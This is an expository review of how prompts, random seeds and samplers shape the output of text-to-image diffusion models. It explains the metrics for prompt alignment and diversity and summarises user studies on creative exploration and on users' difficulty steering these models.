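# Control and Randomness in Pretrained Text-to-Image Models

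## How a prompt and random noise become a picture

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, and an array of random numbers, called the starting noise. Two well-known families are Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs. A company trains such a model once, on a very large collection of captioned pictures, and most people then use it without modifying it. If someone types "a cat on a windowsill" and asks for four pictures, the program generates new starting noise for each one. The pictures may all be good without showing the cat the person had in mind, and with some recent models they may look nearly alike.

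People want these programs to produce pictures that match their intent and differ enough from each other to give them ideas. How well the programs can do either depends a good deal on where the randomness enters.

### From words to pixels

Most recent models have three parts. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes this design for systems such as FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1. The first part, the text encoder, is a pretrained language model. It splits the prompt p into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each. The list of vectors, c = E(p), is called the prompt encoding, and it is the only information about the prompt that the rest of the system receives. The second part, the generator, is a large neural network that removes noise. The third, the decoder, turns the generator's output into pixels.

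The generator works on a latent, an array of numbers that represents the picture but is much smaller than its full set of pixels. An autoencoder has one network that compresses pictures into latents and another, the decoder, that turns latents back into pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) proposed this arrangement to save computation, and brought in the text through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the picture draw on the relevant parts of the prompt encoding. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, built Stable Diffusion 3 on the same general plan and kept the text encoders' weights frozen.

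Training consists of spoiling real pictures with noise and teaching the network to undo the damage. The recipe for spoiling them is a simple mixture:

x(σ) = (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · ε

Here x₀ is the latent of a training picture, and ε is an array of the same size filled with Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve). The noise level σ runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), and x(σ) is the mixture at that level. Older diffusion models use other weights in the mixture. Esser and colleagues write the general form as a · x₀ + b · ε. The formula above is the simplest case, a straight line from picture to noise, and models trained on it are called rectified-flow models.

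The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt encoding, and learns to predict the velocity, ε − x₀, the direction in which the mixture moves as the noise increases. It cannot predict this exactly because many different pictures could produce the same mixture, and the training objective favors the average of the possible answers. At σ = 1 the mixture is pure noise, so the best prediction uses the average of all pictures that fit the prompt, and a particular picture forms only as the noise decreases.

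To generate a new picture, the program starts at σ = 1 with nothing but starting noise and works downwards. The procedure that does this is called the sampler, and one of its denoising steps looks like this:

x(σ′) = x(σ) + (σ′ − σ) · v(x(σ), σ, c)

σ is the current noise level, σ′ is the next, lower one, and v is the velocity that the network predicts. Since σ′ − σ is negative, the step runs against the velocity, away from the noise.

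Suppose one entry of the latent is 2 in the clean picture and −1 in the noise. At σ = 0.5 the mixture is 0.5, and the true velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A step down to σ′ = 0.25 gives 0.5 + (−0.25)(−3) = 1.25, which is exactly the mixture at that noise level. With perfect predictions along a straight path, the sampler could reach the clean picture in one step. Real predictions are averages and trace curved paths, so the sampler takes many small steps and computes a new velocity at each. Every step requires a full run of the network. Few-step models, also called distilled models, are trained to imitate a slower model in a few steps or even one.

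The same velocity also gives an estimate of the finished picture long before sampling ends. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) computes it as x(σ) − σ · v, which in the example is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clean value. A real network's early estimates are poor, and its later ones are better. Methods that correct a picture during sampling can use this estimate as a guide.

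### Where chance enters

A random number generator computes the starting noise from an integer called the seed. Two runs with the same seed, software and settings start from the same noise.

The rest of the process depends on the type of sampler. The update above contains no random term, so it belongs to a deterministic sampler, and the starting noise is the only source of randomness. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced DDIM, a widely used sampler with a parameter, η, that controls how much noise it adds during sampling. At η = 0 it adds none, so the initial latent uniquely determines the picture for a given model and prompt, according to *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026).

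A stochastic sampler draws fresh noise at every step as well. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives the update for rectified flow, which in the notation used here is

x(σ′) = x(σ) + (σ′ − σ) · [v + (g² / 2σ) · ε̂] + g · √(σ − σ′) · z

where z is newly drawn Gaussian noise, g sets how much of it goes in, and ε̂ = x(σ) + (1 − σ) · v is the network's current estimate of the noise in the mixture. The formula looks worse than it is. The sampler takes out somewhat more of the estimated noise than a deterministic sampler would, and puts new noise in its place. With g = 0 the deterministic step comes back.

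In theory, the stochastic sampler adds randomness at more points than the deterministic one but doesn't make the pictures more varied. Both samplers produce the same distribution of mixtures at every noise level, and therefore the same distribution of finished pictures. Practical samplers depart from the theory. *Letting Trajectories Spread* (2025) reports a test in which using stochastic-style steps early and deterministic ones later increased the variation between pictures, but many of them had artifacts, distorted structures or unnatural textures.

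*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested how much the seed affects the picture. It used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the one-step model SDXL Turbo to generate about 46 million pictures from 22,512 prompts, with the same 1,024 seeds for every prompt. A classifier was then trained to identify the seed from a picture. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand tries, but the classifier was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL Turbo, so a seed leaves a recognizable mark on pictures of quite different things.

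In a smaller experiment, swapping one seed for another partway through generation made no visible difference, because the starting noise had already determined the content. This result may be less informative than it sounds, since the experiment used DDIM, which in its deterministic setting adds no later noise for the second seed to change.

### Where a user can act

The pipeline offers a limited number of places to intervene, and each method for steering a pretrained model uses one or more of them.

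| Place | Chance at that point | What a user or a program can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None, unless a language model rewords it at random | The words |
| Prompt encoding | None | The numbers in the encoding, or the encoder that computes them |
| Starting noise | All of it, with a deterministic sampler | The seed, or the array itself |
| Denoising steps | Fresh noise, with a stochastic sampler | The guidance scale, the number of steps, the type of sampler, the unfinished latent |
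| Finished pictures | None | Which ones to keep |

The guidance scale is a number that sets how strongly the prompt influences each denoising step. One way to change the prompt's encoding is to retrain the text encoder. Abdulrahman and colleagues do this while keeping the generator frozen, so that a plain prompt has the effect of a longer, more explicit one.

### Repeatable, controllable, varied

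A model is repeatable if the same seed and settings give the same picture. A user has control to the extent that the picture matches what they intended. Variety means that pictures differ from one another. The kind that matters most here is per-prompt variety, the difference between pictures made from one prompt with different seeds. These concepts are easy to confuse, perhaps because people loosely use "random" to mean both "not repeatable" and "not controlled".

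A program could ignore the prompt and use the seed as a page number in an enormous album of photographs. Seed 12 would always give page 12, so the program would be perfectly repeatable, and its output would be as varied as the album. But the user could control the result only by looking through the album and picking a page they like, which is roughly what selection amounts to.

Abdulrahman and colleagues gave the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model a prompt about a cherry tree in winter, and it produced a tree with spring blossoms. With a fixed seed and a deterministic sampler, the same prompt will produce the same blossoms every time. A new seed produces a different tree, but the user has no way to know from the procedure which seed, if any, will produce bare branches.

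Repeatability still helps users control the picture. If a user keeps the seed fixed and changes one word of the prompt, any difference in the picture comes from that word. It also helps that the picture often keeps its arrangement after a small edit. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, for example, a horse stayed in roughly the same position when only the adjective in the prompt changed.

A method can achieve either control or variety without the other. Zhai and colleagues show this in a toy setting where the "pictures" are points on a plane and a reward between 0 and 1 measures how satisfactory each point is. One existing method, which steers towards high reward, put all four of its points above the required 0.5 but crowded them into a single good region. Another, which pushes candidates apart, spread its four points out, but all of them fell below 0.5. These batches were hand-picked, but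 the same two methods were also at opposite extremes in averages over 200 runs. Anyone who wants a choice among good pictures needs both control and variety, and has to measure both.

### Measuring alignment

The available automatic scores measure prompt alignment, which is how well a picture shows what its prompt says. They can't account for anything the user intended but left out of the prompt.

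The most common is CLIPScore. It rests on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(text vector, picture vector), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The factor 2.5 is there because the cosines they saw ran only from about 0 to 0.4. Others report the bare cosine under the same name, as *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) does, so a 0.30 in one paper can be a 0.75 in another.

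Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to grade captions of existing photographs, and it is good at detecting wrong nouns. When they paired a true caption with one that had a wrong noun, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. CLIPScore is much worse at judging how things relate to each other. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, and so confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". On Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two captions to match up, CLIPScore gets the whole item right 7.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

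As a replacement Lin and colleagues propose VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about pictures. They wrap the prompt in a fixed question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no", and take the probability of "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, question)

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that VQAScore, using a question-answering model trained for the purpose, scores 46.0% on Winoground, far above CLIPScore but far below people. On two collections of human ratings, VQAScore ranked pairs of pictures as people did 71.2% and 64.1% of the time, compared with 54.1% and 50.8% for CLIPScore. VQAScore has the weaknesses of whichever model answers the question, and it gives one number for the whole prompt without showing which part the picture got wrong. Abdulrahman and colleagues address this second problem by having a judge model check a prompt's requirements and reporting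 the share that the picture meets.

Papers often report a reward model's score alongside these. A reward model is trained to rate pictures as people would. Two common ones, PickScore and HPSv2, were adapted from CLIP using human ratings. They measure alignment poorly. On Winoground, Lin and colleagues measured 6.8% for PickScore and 4.0% for HPSv2, both lower than plain CLIPScore. A high reward may mean only that the picture is attractive.

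### Measuring variety

The simplest way to measure variety is to generate several pictures from one prompt and average the distance between every pair. The result depends on how distance is defined, and three definitions are most common.

LPIPS compares two pictures by the activations they produce in each layer of an image-recognition network. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) calibrated it on human judgements of patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which they kept small to focus on low-level similarity. The drawback, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim*, is that LPIPS captures color and texture but misses differences in layout, pose and content. Two pictures of the same cat in the same pose can be far apart by LPIPS if the fur and the wallpaper differ.

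DINO distance is one minus the cosine similarity between two pictures' features, which come from DINO or its successor DINOv2, vision networks trained on unlabeled pictures. It responds to what the pictures contain, but it was not tuned to human judgements of similarity, and Fu and colleagues report that features of this general kind tend to neglect color and layout.

DreamSim is meant as a middle way. It was built from 20,000 triplets, each a reference picture with two variants. People chose the variant closer to the reference, and large vision models were tuned to agree with them. The tuned model matches the human answer 96.16% of the time, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy because the triplets were filtered for cases on which people agree with each other. DreamSim gives much more weight to the main object than to the background, so a set of pictures that differ mostly in setting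 may score lower than a user would expect.

Averages have a weakness of their own, whatever the distance: they do not say how many different pictures a set contains. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from the way ecologists count species, is an attempt to do just that. For n pictures, fill an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every picture to every other, where 1 means identical and 0 means wholly unlike. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which for such a table are never negative and always add up to 1. Then

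Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

with zero eigenvalues contributing nothing. The sum is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the total of 1 spreads over the eigenvalues. The score runs from 1, when all the pictures are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

Take four pictures that form two identical pairs, A, A, B, B, with A and B wholly unlike. The table is

| | A | A | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
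| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The similarity matrix divided by 4 has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and exp(log 2) = 2, so the four pictures count as two effective ones, as they should. The average distance for the same set is 4/6, or 0.67, since two of the six pairs are at distance 0 and the other four are at distance 1. That number is valid but hard to read as a count.

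The count can also mislead. Three identical pictures and one wholly different one have the eigenvalues ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, for a score of about 1.75. Two pairs of identical pictures, with a similarity of 0.5 between the pairs, have the same eigenvalues and therefore the same score, although a user would hardly call the two sets equivalent. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports average Vendi scores of 2.00 and 2.01 for ordinary sets of four pictures from two few-step models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell. A score of 2 out of a maximum of 4 does not mean that the pictures came in pairs. The maximum also depends on the size of the set, so scores for sets of four and sets of eight are not directly comparable.

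The Vendi score also doesn't measure picture quality, so Friedman and Dieng advise reporting a quality measure beside it. For example, the partly stochastic sampler in *Letting Trajectories Spread* raised a pixel-based Vendi score while producing the distorted pictures. An older measure, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), combines quality and variety in a single value. It compares the overall statistics of many generated pictures with those of real photographs, so a bad value can come from poor quality or low variety, and the value doesn't show which.

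The hardest problem for all of these measures is that variety has more than one dimension. Zhang and colleagues had already asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and a fixed distance must give everybody the same answer. *CLPIPS* (2026) likewise criticizes LPIPS for ignoring whether a given user cares about color, composition, content or style.

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard it is for people to judge diversity. Participants saw two sets of four pictures, built so that the right answer was known, and were asked which set was more diverse. They chose the right answer from four options 30.0% of the time, little better than guessing. When the question named the attribute that mattered, such as the color of the apples, accuracy rose to 82.5%. Sets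 of eight were harder, and people reached 77.9% only when they first counted the distinct kinds in each set.

They then checked the Vendi score against 24,591 human judgements of five models. Computed on suitable features, the score agreed with people about 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the two models were further apart. A large difference in Vendi score between two models therefore probably reflects something people would notice. A small difference may not, and in either case the score does not show whether the pictures differ in the way a particular user has in mind.

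## What people use control and chance for

Researchers have learned what users want from text-to-image models mostly by interviewing small groups or watching them work. Several of the most detailed studies date from 2023 and cover older models, which followed prompts less well than current ones. Participants' complaints about particular failures may be out of date, but their reasons for welcoming or resenting surprises are probably less so.

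### A nuisance and a source of ideas

For *Promptify*, Brade, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed six members of Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum: two professional digital artists, two hobbyists and two novices. One said the randomness could "drive me crazy", because what they were looking for might get lost. Another thought that "randomness is a big factor in the quality of the images". A third had noticed that the pictures often jumped between styles when the prompt was too simple.

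All six had settled on the remedy of making batches of 30 to 50 pictures and searching them for ones with the right subject and style and no obvious defects. Randomness spoils many of the pictures in a batch, but without it there would be no point in making more than one. A hobbyist who illustrated role-playing games also used randomness to get ideas. They gave the model a vague description of a minor character, looked through many versions, and rewrote the prompt to follow the ones they liked. The hobbyist found it hard to return to the style of an earlier picture.

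Six enthusiasts are too few to show how common either attitude is, but a larger group divided in much the same way. In *Using Text-to-Image Generation for Architectural Design Ideation* (Paananen, Oppenlaender and Visuri, 2023), 17 architecture students designed a culture center on a small island. Each student had about 80 minutes with one of three models (Midjourney v4, DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion 1.5) to produce a floor plan, an interior view and a sample of the facade. In a questionnaire about what mattered most for the task, they put exploration first. They disagreed about whether future tools should let them control the randomness. Some wanted predictable results so that they could concentrate on their own design, while others thought unpredictable results gave them more to work with. One student regretted searching for particular things and wished they had let the program produce more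 and seen how it could go wrong.

The errors in the floor plans were less inspiring. The plans had oddly shaped rooms and missing doors, and one student who couldn't get a usable plan turned to a more experimental image instead. Even within this one early session, the value of a surprise depended on what the picture was for, because an unexpected interior can suggest an idea for a building, but a room without a door is usually just a mistake.

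Whether people welcome chance may depend partly on how much they have already decided. *PromptPaint* (Chung and Adar, 2023), a tool built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, lets people mix prompts as painters mix colors and apply them to chosen parts of the canvas. Eight hobbyists and novices spent ten minutes with each of its four functions, making whatever they liked. Seven named the model's complexity and randomness as a limitation, and people with a more concrete picture in mind tended to be more dissatisfied. The one participant who rated the tool's support for creativity neutral or negative had very definite expectations.

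This makes sense because many different pictures can satisfy a vague goal. Still, it is an impression from eight people. Chung and Adar did not assign goals or measure how concrete each one was, as experiments can by giving people a picture to reproduce.

A definite goal can also change. In *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026), a participant drawing with a diffusion model had a clear idea, changed it because of what the model added, and called this a "happy accident". In *reComposer*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) interviewed three practitioners at a large technology company and report that creators rarely begin with a fully specified picture. They look at early results partly to find out what they want.

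Li and colleagues gave eight professionals a tool that breaks a request into editable decisions, such as subject, composition and palette, before a recent Gemini model makes the picture. The participants felt more in control than when they used prompts alone. So even with much newer models, people seem to want help working out what they want as well as getting the model to make it.

### One-click variations

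Prompt logs cover far more people than interviews do, but researchers can't ask those people what they were trying to do. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 145,000 prompts from two services. One was the Discord chat server where people typed prompts for Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The other was Pick-a-Pic, a website whose logs date from January 2023. Pick-a-Pic showed two pictures for each prompt and asked the user to click on the better one. It then replaced the other with a new picture from the same prompt.

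Torricelli and colleagues matched each of the 992 Pick-a-Pic users with a Discord user who had made a similar number of submissions. The Discord users wrote 58.0 different prompts on average, compared with 8.7 for the Pick-a-Pic users. On Discord, 63% of users changed topic at least half the time. Almost all Pick-a-Pic users did so less than once in five submissions, and 26% never did. Pick-a-Pic prompts were also shorter and stayed short, while Discord users' prompts grew longer as they went on. Torricelli and colleagues conclude that one-click variations slow exploration.

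They may well do so, but part of the gap arises because the Pick-a-Pic log records every click as another submission of the same prompt. Suppose someone writes five prompts on five topics and clicks nine times after each. The log shows 50 submissions and four changes of topic, a rate of about 8%. Someone who writes the same five prompts without clicking has a rate of 100%. Because the matching used the number of submissions, it would pair the first person with someone who had typed around 50 prompts.

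The two services differed in more than the button. Pick-a-Pic existed to collect ratings, so a user who kept clicking may just have been following the site's instructions. People chose which service to use, and those who like writing prompts may have preferred Discord. Repeating a prompt on Discord also tended to give the same or a very similar picture, so users had to change the words to see something new. Torricelli and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for differences in users' attitudes. Isolating the button's effect would require giving it to a random half of one service's users and comparing their behavior with that of the other half.

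It is also unclear whether a change of topic is a good sign. Torricelli and colleagues treat it as exploration and assume a loose link with creativity. But the architecture students usually started over only when they moved to another part of the task or when the results were unsatisfactory, so some of the topic changes on Discord could have been people giving up.

### When pictures narrow the search

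Design fixation is the tendency to stick to the features of an example when looking for new ideas. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether an image generator helps people avoid it. They randomly assigned 60 people with some visual design experience to three equal groups. All participants saw the same example of a chatbot avatar, a friendly robot with 14 features such as an antenna and a heart, and had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatar ideas as possible. One group worked unaided, one could use Google Image Search, and one could use Midjourney V4, Midjourney's default model when the experiment ran in May 2023.

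The Midjourney group copied more of the robot. For a typical participant, the estimated increase was from about 24% of the robot's features to about 35% (an effect of 0.32 on the statistical model's scale, with an 89% interval from 0.11 to 0.54). The figure with image search was about 33%, so the experiment provides little evidence that generated pictures cause more copying than pictures in general.

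The paper also reports fewer ideas, less variety and lower originality in the Midjourney group, but these findings are much weaker. The intervals for the number of ideas and for variety both include zero, and originality was only 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

The prompts may help explain the copying. Participants wrote 117 of them, and 44% contained at least one word from the written brief. Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt, but if the prompt described a kind, intelligent robot, all four would still show robots. Humanoid robots much like the example appeared in 44% of the pictures. The more of the example's features appeared in the latest pictures, the more tended to appear in the next sketch (a correlation of 0.56).

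Other participants moved away from the example robot but then fixated on another idea. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces, all close to what Midjourney had generated. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", and their fixation score doesn't detect it because a woman's face has little in common with a robot. Another participant found new directions by changing the subject of the prompt, going from "dragon" through "mother love" and "Einstein bot" to an abstract design that looked nothing like the example. The experiment compared tools and did not vary the amount of randomness, so it can't show whether a more unpredictable generator would have helped the others.

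### Asking for variety

If users have to supply new directions themselves, a program could make those directions easier to ask for. For *IdeaBlocks*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) first watched seven people design mascots with several image models. The participants had no good way to tell the models how far to stray from their idea. They tried phrases such as "various styles", but the results were often too alike or too random.

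IdeaBlocks has a slider that runs from typical to atypical. The user chooses a property, such as a mascot's character, and types a direction, such as "street musician". For a property described in words, a language model generates 100 suggestions, some close to the direction and some far from it. The program ranks them by similarity to the direction, keeps the group that matches the slider's setting, and picks four that differ from one another. The language model then turns each of the four into a prompt for the image model, DALL-E 3. Most of the variety comes from the wording of the prompts, so it doesn't depend on getting a lucky random seed.

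Twelve designers spent 20 minutes with IdeaBlocks and 20 minutes with a plainer version, which had the same canvas and image model, ordinary text prompts, and access to ChatGPT. They made an average of 123 pictures with IdeaBlocks and 58 with the plainer version, and the pictures made with IdeaBlocks were 12.5% more visually diverse. Choi and colleagues measured diversity as the distance between the two least similar pictures in a session. Adding pictures can raise that number but never lower it, so some of the gain may come just from making more pictures.

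The designers were happier with the diversity of their results (5.67 against 4.42 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the results as somewhat more creative (5.67 against 5.00), but with 12 people that difference could easily be due to chance. The kind of variety a tool provides also matters. Participants in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) wanted to set the categories and their proportions themselves, and *T-DIG* (2026) assumes that useful diversity depends on the person and their goals.

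### Is chance for early work and control for late work?

A common view is that chance is useful at the beginning of a project, when people want ideas, and control at the end, when they know what they want. Several studies are consistent with this view. The graphic designers interviewed for *What's Next?* (2024) found image generators particularly useful in the early, conceptual stages. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), 86.7% of participants said that AI had helped them generate ideas, while people still led the evaluation. In some *PromptMap* (2025) sessions, users first explored widely, then selected satisfactory results and refined those prompts.

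The first two of these studies show when people find the tools useful, but not when they find randomness useful. Designers may use generators early because generators are bad at the later work. *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) describes current tools as less suited to refinement, where a designer adjusts a picture step by step. If that is the reason, early use of the tools is weak evidence that randomness helps at that stage. The architecture study, the fixation experiment and the IdeaBlocks comparison can't show whether randomness is more useful early than late either, because all three gave people only early-stage tasks.

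Some of the evidence points the other way. The fixation experiment tested about the earliest stage of design work, and seeing varied pictures did not stop people from fixating on the example. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) describes an ideation tool that produced deliberately rough pictures to keep users from settling on an idea too soon. Users were not told why the pictures were rough, and some took the unexpected results for "technical glitches". *Interaction Design with Generative AI* (2024), which followed designers through four phases of a project, found that highly detailed prompts worked better in the early phases and repeated prompting worked better in the later ones.

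Chance can also be useful late in the process. Among the people Brade and colleagues interviewed, those with weaker graphics cards refined their prompts on batches of two to ten pictures. Once they were satisfied with the wording, they generated a large batch, using different seeds to produce the candidates.

People also switch back and forth between looking for ideas and refining them. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with one mode for each. In its study, 24 people made posters with both the tool and ChatGPT, and their pictures were more novel and diverse with the tool. In one session described in the paper, the user refined a picture twice, went back to look for other ideas, and then refined a new one. The tool's two modes encourage this switching, so the session is weak evidence of what people do unprompted. But some of the architecture students,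 using ordinary interfaces, also returned to lines of prompts they had abandoned.

Designers often want to fix one part of a picture and leave another open. They may have settled on a style years ago but not know what the next picture should show, so the early-or-late question can have different answers for different parts of the same picture. *Broadening Design Exploration with Text-to-Image Model* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025), a study of six designers, quotes one who was drawing a soft cloud and wanted its shape to vary while the drawing style stayed the same. Six other designers later used IdeaBlocks for three days and could reuse earlier choices either exactly or in a form adapted to the new project. They reused visual choices such as styles and palettes exactly 35 times and in adapted form 9 times. They reused choices such as characters and poses exactly 18 times and in adapted form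 17 times.

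## Why pictures miss what the user meant

Suppose someone wants a birthday card with three ginger kittens and two grey ones asleep in a basket. They type "3 ginger kittens and 2 grey kittens" and get five kittens on a lawn, four of them ginger. They put "exactly" in front of each number, and the next picture is a cartoon. The prompt never mentioned a basket, but it did specify three ginger kittens, and the model still drew four. The user also had no way to know that adding "exactly" could change the style.

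A picture can miss what the user meant because the prompt leaves something out, because the model gets wrong something the prompt includes, or because the user can't predict how a change of wording will affect the picture. A longer prompt would have put the kittens in a basket, but it might not have fixed their colors, and each added word could change the picture in a way the user didn't expect.

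A prompt inevitably leaves out some details of the picture. For *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou (2023) ran an online game in which players tried to match a target picture by prompting Stable Diffusion 2.1. The average prompt had about 20 words, while the picture had more than 260,000 pixels. The model fills in whatever the prompt doesn't specify, using the starting noise and patterns in its training pictures.

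### What a model can make and what a user can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split a user's disappointment into two parts. Let r(x) be the value a user puts on picture x. Let X be the set of all possible pictures, S the set of pictures the model can produce, and h the picture the user ends up with. Write r*(X) and r*(S) for the value of the best picture in each set. Then

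r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The producibility gap is the value lost because the model can't make the ideal picture. The steerability gap is the value lost because the user doesn't get the best picture the model can make. If the ideal picture is worth 10 to the user, the model's best possible picture is worth 9, and the user gives up with one worth 4, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 5. Training a better image model might not help this user much, because most of the loss is in the steerability gap.

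Omissions and unpredictable wording both belong to the steerability gap. Mistakes in depicting what the prompt specifies can be problems of either steerability or producibility. If another seed or wording would give three ginger kittens and two grey ones, the model can make the picture and the user hasn't found how to get it, which is a steerability problem. Failing to get 90 separate kittens is a producibility problem if no combination of prompt and seed would ever give them.

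The two parts are hard to measure separately because the values are in the user's head and nobody can search everything a model can produce. Vafa and colleagues get around both problems by taking the goal from the model. They generate a picture from a random caption, show it to someone, and ask that person to reproduce it with the same model. The goal is in S, so the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining distance between the goal and the user's picture counts as steerability gap.

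This test covered ten models, including DALL-E 3, FLUX.1 dev and several versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. 277 people worked on 554 goal pictures, with five attempts at each, and saw each result before writing the next prompt. Other people rated 60% of the attempted reproductions unsatisfactory, including 27% that they rated very unsatisfactory, and were very satisfied with only 10%.

Reproducing one particular picture is a stricter task than most people set themselves. Someone who wants a kitten in a basket would accept many different pictures, and the interviews with designers suggest that people often have no complete picture in mind. The participants could also look at their goal the whole time, an advantage ordinary users don't have. The 60% is therefore better evidence that a picture is hard to describe well enough for a model to reproduce it, even when the user can see it. It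 is a poor estimate of how often people are unhappy with their pictures in everyday use.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to measure how much of this came from the model failing to follow the prompt. They showed judges a user's prompt and asked whether it better described the goal picture or the picture it had produced. For first prompts, judges chose the goal picture 54% of the time, which isn't very informative because judges who thought both pictures fitted equally well would presumably choose it about half the time. By the fifth prompt, this had risen to 62%. It looks as though people got better at describing the goal picture, but the models' pictures did not improve to match the descriptions.

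### Rewording is partly guesswork

In 62% of comparisons, judges found the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash, a model from Luma Labs. So people learned something from looking at their results, though very little with some models.

Comparing the first attempt with the best makes the improvement look larger. The best was on average 23% more similar to the goal, as measured by DreamSim. But the best of several tries will beat the first on average even if nobody learns anything, just as a single roll of a die averages 3.5 and the best of five rolls averages about 5.4.

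To see how much of the gain could have come this way, Vafa and colleagues ran a blind control on 100 of the human sessions. They had GPT-4o, a language model, write more detailed variations of the user's first prompt without showing it the goal or any of the generated pictures. They made a picture from each variation, took the one closest to the goal, and compared its improvement over the user's first picture with the user's own improvement. Blind rewriting reached 52% of the human improvement with as many rewrites as the user had made, and 87% with 20 rewrites.

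That 52% of the human improvement was not necessarily all luck. GPT-4o was told to add detail, and the goals came from a collection of long, dense captions, so the extra detail may have brought the prompts generally closer to the originals. Each attempt also used a new random seed, which changes the picture even if the words barely change. Still, people who saw the goal and their results over four rounds gained only about twice as much as a program given neither.

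The game ArtWhisperer scored each picture from 0 to 100 by its CLIP similarity to the target and showed the player the score. The researchers collected 51,026 attempts from about 2,250 players. Players mostly made small edits to their previous prompt. These edits raised the score 48.6% of the time, barely changed it 10.2% of the time, and lowered it about 41% of the time.

Vodrahalli and Zou found little sign that a prompt closer to the one behind the target gives a picture closer to the target. They used CLIP's text vectors to compare each player's first and best prompts with the target's own prompt. Compared with the first prompt, the best one was about as likely to be farther from the target's prompt as closer to it. Quite different descriptions led to similar pictures. This is good news for people who don't write like everyone else, but it also means that a user can't judge a new wording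 by how reasonable it sounds.

Some of the unpredictability comes from what the user doesn't know about the model. When the target showed a famous person or landmark, players who named it in at least one prompt needed fewer attempts than players who never did. GPT-4 also played the game, with the same pictures and scores as feedback, and kept improving for about 15 rounds. It did at least as well as people in every category of target, even after adjusting for the quality of its first prompt. The feedback evidently contains information that most people don't use. Words may also be an awkward way to use it. In another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, people who picked from suggested pictures improved more than twice as much as people who rewrote their prompts.

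### Fewer seeds, easier steering

A model that could make only one picture would be perfectly steerable but nearly useless. Vafa and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a few-step model. They compared the ordinary model, which can use about 4.3 billion seeds, with versions restricted to one, two or three seeds.

The steerability test was the reproduction test with the goal and all the attempts limited to the allowed seeds. In the one-seed version, every attempt used the same seed as the goal. In the two-seed version, each attempt used either the goal's seed or the other one, chosen at random. The score was the average DreamSim similarity between the attempts and the goal.

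To measure producibility, the researchers took 50 goal pictures made by models outside the Stable Diffusion family and tested how close each restricted version could come to them. A language model wrote slight variations of the prompt used for each goal picture. The researchers then generated pictures from combinations of these prompts and the allowed seeds, trying at most 30 combinations per goal, and kept the closest picture.

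Users came closer to their goals with versions that had fewer seeds, but those versions could not match pictures from other models as closely. This is one of the most direct measurements of the trade-off between control and variety, though both results are somewhat misleading.

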